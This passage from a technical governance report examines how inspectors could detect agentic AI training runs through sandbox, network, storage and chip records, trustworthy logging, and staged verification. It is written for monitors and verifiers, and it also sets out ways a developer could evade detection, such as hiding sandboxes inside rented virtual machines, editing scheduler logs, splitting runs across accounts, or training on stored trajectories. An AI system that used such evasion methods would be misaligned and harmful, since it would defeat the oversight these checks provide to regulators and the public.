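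- **Stored files:** The recorded attempts and the new copies of the model remain, but the recordings are small. Sun and colleagues discarded attempts longer than 80,000 tokens, so all 5,700 would fit in about 1.8 GB at four bytes per token.

Chip telemetry is more useful for detecting supervised fine-tuning on text from an agent than for detecting reinforcement learning, because existing classifiers have been tested on supervised fine-tuning, including disguised versions. These classifiers could detect that a model was being trained, but not whether the training text came from an agent.

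The training job can also be short. Sun and colleagues trained on at most 2.3 billion tokens, counting all five passes through their examples. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, so their 32-billion-parameter model would need a few hundred GPU-hours on recent chips. Alibaba's week-long reinforcement learning run used roughly a thousand times as much compute.

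If the developer bought or downloaded the recordings, its own data center would never have run the sandboxes. The published results for this kind of training cover models with 3 to 35 billion parameters, so they don't show how much it could improve a frontier model.

### Whether the strongest agents need real environments

Large runs will stay visible if the best agents need real sandboxes. Huang and colleagues write that reliable agents require large-scale reinforcement learning in "real, isolated execution environments". Their paper describes a platform built for this purpose and doesn't test the alternatives. But DeepSeek's 3 million sandboxes a day suggest that the company considers them worthwhile, and Amazon, Tencent and Cursor have made similar investments.

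Some experimental evidence supports this. Simulated training helped the Qwen team's larger model much less than its smaller one, although the larger model started with a much higher score. The team's best simulator scored 68 out of 100 for predicting the results of software work but only 38 for web searches. For coding tasks, real tests provide a more accurate reward than a model's guess.

*DockSmith* (2026) describes building a working container as both a major bottleneck and a useful skill. The bottleneck explains why researchers want to avoid this work, but training a model to do it also improved the model's performance on three tests of coding and command-line work.

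Developers have less need for real environments if they can do part of the training without them. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025) trained agents first on simulated experience and then in real environments. The agents improved further in the second stage, with far fewer real interactions than usual. A frontier developer that adopted this approach would still need sandboxes, but a monitor who expected a certain number of sandboxes per GPU could mistake its training run for a much smaller one.

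Frontier developers will probably keep using large numbers of real sandboxes for tasks that a program can grade, such as coding. Simulation is more likely to take over where real environments are hard to build or reset. Better simulators could change this, and nobody has published a comparison of the two approaches on a frontier coding agent.

Monitoring could therefore plausibly catch a long reinforcement learning run that uses thousands of real sandboxes and sends new weights to separate generation accelerators. This could still work if the sandboxes don't use containers, as long as the monitor has process records, or if they are rented, as long as the rental company cooperates. A run with a separate simulator is a borderline case, because the monitor would have to recognize it from traffic between accelerators.

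A monitor that looks for sandboxes, network traffic and storage would probably miss supervised training on stored attempts, reinforcement learning in which the model supplies its own environment, and small runs whose sandboxes fit on the GPU servers. On current evidence, it is more likely to miss a developer copying the skills of existing agents than a developer training the most capable agent yet. This is a serious gap for any rule that prohibits agents above a fixed level of ability, because once one developer has trained such an agent, others can train on its recorded attempts.

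## Getting trustworthy records and reaching a decision

A monitor can miss even a training run with thousands of real sandboxes if the monitor's records are false or incomplete. The company that runs the machines normally keeps the records, and it may also be the company under investigation. Before relying on a record, a monitor needs to know who could have altered it and what to compare it with.

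### Who holds the records

A cloud provider watching a customer has the advantage of owning the machines. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed that providers keep records for regulators and check what their largest AI customers are doing. Providers already bill by hardware and time, and the paper describes the billing records as very difficult for a customer to alter. Providers also measure power use and network traffic to keep their systems running. A customer could distort those measurements by changing its workload, but would probably lose performance.

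The provider can't see what runs inside a rented machine. A customer that rents 50 large virtual machines and runs its own Kubernetes scheduler inside them could start thousands of sandboxes a day, while the provider's billing records would show only 50 machines running continuously. The customer would hold the scheduler log and could delete entries, rename images or list the wrong job as a sandbox's owner. It could also split a training run across several accounts or providers.

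A developer with its own data center holds every record and could alter any of them. Heim and colleagues want their scheme to cover companies that supply their own computing, but such a company would be reporting on itself. Records can also be wrong even when nobody is dishonest. For example, Amazon's researchers found that sandboxes labelled as having no outgoing access could all reach the internet.

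An outside inspector has no records at first and must either accept copies or install recording equipment. For AI chips, Baker and colleagues suggest putting electricity meters on each server's power supply, protected by tamper-evident packaging and cameras. Inspectors would read the meters' logs on site, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear facilities. The same meters would work on CPU racks, but they would show only when the racks were busy, not what they were running.

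| Record | Usual holder | How it could be wrong | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing and virtual-machine records | Cloud provider, or the developer at its own site | Work split between accounts; a developer's own edits | Power meters on the CPU racks |
| Container scheduler log | Whoever runs the scheduler, often the customer | Missing entries, false image names or owners | Flow records, processor accounting |
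| Flow records | Cloud provider or network operator | Missing connections, or a relay that hides the destination | A network tap that the inspector controls |
| Storage requests | Storage operator | Local copies of images that hide repeated use | Sandbox starts in the scheduler log |
| GPU job records and the learner's reads | Developer | A training job listed as an evaluation | Chip telemetry |

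A cryptographic commitment makes later changes to a log detectable. At the end of each hour, the operator runs that hour's log through a hash function, which produces a short code. An altered log would produce a different code. The operator gives the code to the inspector and keeps the log. Months later, the inspector can ask for any hour's log and check that it produces the same code.

The commitment doesn't show that the log was true when the operator wrote it. To test that, an inspector could pick sandbox addresses at random from the flow records and look for each one in the scheduler log. If the log leaves out 1% of the sandboxes, *n* checks will find at least one missing entry with this probability:

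1 − 0.99ⁿ

This is 63% for 100 checks and 95% for 300, however many sandboxes there are. The sample has to come from the flow records, because sampling the log could never reveal a missing entry. The method suits a system like Amazon's, where every sandbox has its own address. At DeepSeek, where all the sandboxes on a server share an address, the inspector would have to sample from processor accounting.

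### Why accelerators are easier to track

Most plans for verifying AI agreements focus on AI chips, with good reason. Harack, Trager and colleagues note in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the Dutch company ASML makes all the lithography machines needed for cutting-edge chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates the chips' manufacture. Governments could therefore record the chips near where they are made.

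A chip registry would list each chip's unique identifier and current owner. NVIDIA's H100 already contains a secret key that could help identify it, although Harack and colleagues warn that the security of such keys is uncertain. If inspectors update the registry only when they visit, photographs of glitter glued to each chip might be enough to identify the chips. NVIDIA shipped 3.76 million data-center GPUs in 2023, a large but countable number.

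Ordinary processors, by contrast, are "nearly ubiquitous". A registry would have to cover almost every server in the country to be sure of including the 160 or so in one DeepSeek unit. Even then, it would give little information about how the servers are used, because a company can turn a database server into a sandbox server by installing different software.

A more practical approach is to register the accelerators and follow their connections. A CPU server would be relevant only if it exchanged traffic with registered accelerators, whether it was in the next room or in another company's data center. This would cover rented sandboxes and exclude nearly all other servers. It would miss commands that never leave a GPU server, but that server would already be in the registry.

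### What existing proposals would monitor

Heim and colleagues proposed a scheme centered on workload classification. The provider would first list which of its hardware configurations could train a frontier model. It would then record known workloads on them and use the recordings to set thresholds or train a classifier. Customers who wanted this hardware would declare what they planned to use it for. The provider would check their declarations automatically and investigate doubtful cases.

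Heim and colleagues expected frontier training to use accelerators at a fairly constant rate and to have little contact with outside networks. Agentic reinforcement learning can differ in both ways, because the learner may wait a long time for attempts to finish, and a run with rented sandboxes constantly sends commands to outside networks.

Baker and colleagues treat classification as only a supplement to stronger methods, such as rerunning samples of declared work and checking whether the results match. For training, a verifier would take two consecutive saved copies of the model and repeat the steps between them. To prevent forgery, the verifier can require that training examples come in a random order. This defence doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the model produces the examples during training, so Baker and colleagues suggest checking how the examples were generated.

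Sandbox records could help with that check. If the operator has kept the environment images and commands, a verifier could rerun some of the attempts in fresh sandboxes and compare the output and rewards with the recorded ones. Differences would not always mean forgery, since programs that depend on the time or the internet can give different results each time they run.

Baker and colleagues would use network taps, devices that copy traffic as it passes, to intercept data moving between AI chips. Cankaya also proposes taps in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. These taps would instead sit on the link between a group of accelerators and the rest of the data center. For inference, a group could be as small as a few hundred accelerators. The taps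 would send out only hashes, and the operator would keep the traffic. Inspectors would later choose random samples, and computers inside the data center would rerun that work to check it.

This tap position is promising for detecting agents. If the sandboxes are outside the group, both their output and the model's next commands cross the tap. A verifier could give the model the recorded output and check that it produces the recorded command. But monitoring training would require a larger perimeter or additional taps on much faster links. Cankaya also lists the mix of traffic entering and leaving AI data centers as an open question.

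Harack and colleagues suggest using human inspectors, who would notice little beyond a building's layout, its equipment and how the machines are connected. Inspecting millions of chips frequently would be infeasible, so the proposal limits visits to initial checks of all the hardware, rechecks after maintenance or on request, and random samples. An inspector can't recognize a sandbox server by sight, but could trace which CPU racks are connected to the accelerators.

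None of the four proposals makes sandbox servers a target of monitoring. Heim and colleagues come closest, because a provider's billing records cover all the machines it rents out, but their proposal selects customers by the accelerators they rent. Harack and colleagues imagine a regime that inspects all equipment in a data center, but only to show how large the task could become. Baker and colleagues suggest moving non-AI work to CPUs so that verifiers don't have to distinguish it from AI work. This makes sense for a physics simulation, but a sandbox can be essential to AI training without doing any AI computation.

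### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators have recently gained access that could make many of these inferences unnecessary. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced an early partner that month, but acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how to report it.

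Under Anthropic's program, a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, began to receive "employee-like access" in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions of information such as customer data and certain details of model architecture.

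OpenAI's program is narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors receive what each assessment requires, which can include saved models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay to review the company's alignment evaluations, which look for behaviour such as deception.

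NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Altman promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the program falls short of the pledge.

METR's two assessments at OpenAI focus on the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Staff who study that run from the inside don't need traffic patterns to know that it is training, but they could still miss another run elsewhere in the company. Anthropic says embedded evaluators can verify whether a company keeps its safety commitments. To verify a pause like OpenAI's in September, they would need a complete list of jobs across all the company's clusters, and sandbox and network records could help them check that no jobs were missing from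 the list.

### Limiting what the records reveal

Scheduler and flow records contain no code, but they can still be sensitive. Image names can reveal which software a company is working on, and weight copies can reveal an unreleased model's size and the pace of its training. Anthropic considers compute and training information commercially sensitive. A cloud provider's flow records can also expose its other customers' business relationships and how busy they are.

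Replacing image names with digests may not hide what a customer is running. Many collections of agent tasks are public, so anyone can calculate the digests of their images and look for matches. The operator can prevent this by mixing a secret key into the calculation and changing the key every week. Requests for the same image would still have matching codes within the week, so a monitor could measure repetition without identifying the image.

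The operator could also calculate the burst ratio, idle share and other measurements itself and release only the results. An inspector would then check the calculations against the committed logs for a few randomly chosen hours. Cankaya proposes a secure environment inside the data center for this kind of work. Each side would use computers it trusts, and only a result in an agreed format could leave.

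Some protections make detection harder. In Cankaya's design, the operator can forward the hashes in batches or at random times so that nobody can use their timing to smuggle out information. But many signs of agent training depend on timing, sometimes to within a few seconds, and an inspector looking for them might have to trust the times in the operator's own records.

Monitoring fewer customers also protects privacy. Heim and colleagues calculate that training with 10²⁶ operations, then a US reporting threshold, would take about 60,000 H100 GPUs for 90 days, and few customers can rent that many. But that is about 250 times the GPU-hours of Alibaba's week-long run on 3,000 GPUs. A rule meant to cover agent training on Alibaba's scale would need a much lower threshold, which would expose more companies to monitoring.

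### From cheap records to intrusive ones

A monitor can limit intrusion by starting with summaries and asking for details only when needed. The following untested procedure combines the signs from earlier sections.

| Step | Records | Reason to continue |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fleet activity | Numbers of sandbox starts, lifetimes, processor use | Many sandboxes alternate between short bursts of work and waiting |
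| 2. Link to accelerators | Flow records, GPU scheduler log | The same sandboxes and accelerators exchange messages over many turns, or pause together |
| 3. Weight synchronization | Network counters, chip telemetry | The linked accelerators repeatedly receive new weights, or the same job runs backward passes |
| 4. Questions to the operator | Declared purpose, project accounts, log of what the learner read | The answers conflict with the records, or the rule requires more detail |
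| 5. Inspection of selected jobs | Trajectory files, saved models, training code | None; the monitor decides |

The first step should remove customers with few sandboxes, along with most batch jobs. The second should remove software tests and crawlers. Deployed agents and evaluations will often pass both, so the third step matters most for separating them from training. If the learner and the generation software share GPUs, the monitor should look for backward passes instead of weight copies.

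The operator's answers are useful because the monitor can test them. If the operator says a job is an evaluation, the monitor can check the weight copies and the learner's log. If the operator says the agents work for customers, the monitor should also ask whether it trains on the customers' sessions, as Cursor does, because a truthful answer about the sandboxes alone could leave out the training.

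Inspectors may be able to identify trajectories prepared for training from the names of data fields alone, without reading the developer's code. They can then check the learner's log to see whether the learner used those trajectories. Inspectors should choose which jobs to examine only after the operator has committed to its logs, so that the operator can't prepare a convincing record for just those jobs.

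Where to start depends on the rule. If chip telemetry has already revealed a training run, the monitor can go straight to the second step to find out whether the model is learning to act. If all training is supposed to have stopped, any sign of an active learner matters, with or without sandboxes.

The monitor should also run the later steps on a few randomly chosen customers whom the first step cleared. Otherwise it would never learn how many training runs the first step misses, such as those that use simulated environments.

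Some cases will remain unresolved. Cankaya notes that a mismatch between records can come from cheating, a hardware fault or an error in the verification software. An agreement could collapse if inspectors treated every error as a violation, but letting operators dismiss every mismatch as a fault would make cheating easy. He recommends that both sides agree beforehand on a series of increasingly detailed disclosures, continuing until they can attribute the problem to error or malice. For agent training, the agreement could require the operator to produce the learner's log within a set number of days of an alarm.

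### How often an alarm would be right

Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high in practice, given the consequences of wrongly reporting a customer to a regulator. An example with assumed numbers shows why. Suppose a provider has 1,000 customers and ten of them train agents. A test detects 90% of the ten and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990:

correct alarms = 10 × 0.90 = 9

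false alarms = 990 × 0.05 = 49.5

The test flags about 58 customers, and only 15% of them are training agents. Most of the alarms are false because customers who don't train agents outnumber those who do by 99 to 1.

If the provider applies a second test of the same quality to the flagged customers, and the two tests make their errors independently, 8.1 correct alarms and about 2.5 false ones remain, so about 77% of the alarms are correct. But the second test can only remove customers from the flagged group, so the provider now misses about two of the ten training customers instead of one.

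The assumption that the two tests are independent is doubtful. Suppose the first test looks for idle sandboxes and the second for long exchanges with accelerators. An evaluation has both because it is real agent work, and a busy coding assistant has both too. If the second test wrongly flags half of the first test's false alarms instead of 5%, almost 25 false alarms remain, and only about 25% of the remaining alarms are correct.

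A third test should therefore look for something that evaluations and deployed agents usually lack, such as frequent new weights. If it also had a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, and its errors were independent of those of the first two, about 85% of the remaining alarms would be correct. But the three tests together would have missed almost three of the ten customers the provider was looking for.

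The share of alarms that are correct also depends on whom the provider tests. If ten of 20 large AI developers train agents, the first test alone would give, on average, nine correct alarms and 0.5 false ones, so about 95% of its alarms would be correct. This is another reason to begin with customers who have many accelerators.

Repeated testing can undo these gains. If customers were tested every week, with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm each time, 93% of innocent customers would receive at least one false alarm in a year. In practice, the same customers would probably set off the alarm repeatedly because their work doesn't change. A published false-alarm rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows whether it applies to a recording, a job or a customer over a year.

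### An experiment to test a detector

No published detector yet appears to use sandbox, network and storage records together. The nearest example in Cankaya's survey is a language model that Hausenloy and Li set up as an inspector. It distinguished training from inference using power, utilization, memory, clock speeds and temperature, the same kinds of measurements that existing chip classifiers use.

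The most important comparison in a new experiment would be between pairs of runs that are identical except for learning. In both runs, the same model would attempt the same tasks on the same machines and have its attempts graded, but a learner would update the weights in only one. If a detector can't tell the two runs apart, it is detecting agents rather than their training.

It would also need to cope with a wider range of work:

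| Group | Workloads |
|---|---|
| Agent training | Synchronous and asynchronous runs; coding, browsing and desktop tasks; full and compressed weight copies; separate and shared GPUs |
| Other training | Supervised fine-tuning; reinforcement learning on mathematics; reinforcement learning that uses sandboxes only to grade code |
| Agents without training | Evaluations of one model and of successive versions; deployed agents with real users; agents that build environments |
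| Neither | Software tests, web crawlers, batch jobs |

Researchers should report results separately for runs that use simulated environments, runs that use sandboxes without containers, and runs that train on customers' sessions, because an average could hide a complete failure on any of them. For the last group in the table, they could supplement their own runs with records of real data-center workloads that Google and Alibaba have released.

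Each run should produce a scheduler log, hypervisor counters, processor accounting once a second, flow records, storage requests and chip telemetry. The training software's own record of weight updates would serve as the ground truth. The researchers should test chip telemetry alone, then add the other records one at a time. This would show whether sandbox records improve on the chip measurements that a monitor may already have, and whether the improvement justifies the loss of privacy.

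The researchers should test the detector on systems that were not in its training data. If they train it on runs from three training frameworks, they should test it on a fourth, preferably on a different cluster. Splitting one run into short recordings and using some for training and others for testing would greatly overstate the detector's performance, because the recordings would share the same software, tasks and hardware.

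The number of runs determines how small an error rate the experiment can establish. If a detector raised no false alarms in 300 independent runs, the researchers could be 95% confident that its true false-alarm rate is below 1% for work of that kind. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a false alarm. Researchers need fewer runs to estimate the detection rate, but if a detector found 90 of 100 training runs, its true detection rate could still plausibly be anywhere from 82% to 95%.

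A hundred pairs of runs, with each run using 16 GPUs for an assumed ten hours, would take 32,000 GPU-hours. At the public rental price Amazon's researchers used, about $20 an hour for each B200 GPU, the pairs would cost about $640,000, not counting the other workloads. Cheaper GPUs would reduce the cost in proportion.

The published results should include:

- the share of training runs missed at false-alarm rates of 1% and 0.1%, for each type of workload
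- how often two tests are wrong about the same job, since the calculation for combined tests depends on it
- how long the detector needs to observe a run
- how the results change when some records are missing or false
- how much a disguise slows training or raises its cost

A second team should try to disguise training runs without knowing exactly how the detector works, and then again with full knowledge of it.

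Experiments with 16 GPUs can't establish how well a detector would work on a frontier run, but embedded evaluators could help to find out. With OpenAI's permission, METR could apply a finished detector to the company's largest reinforcement learning run and to its evaluations, then publish only the numbers of correct and incorrect results.
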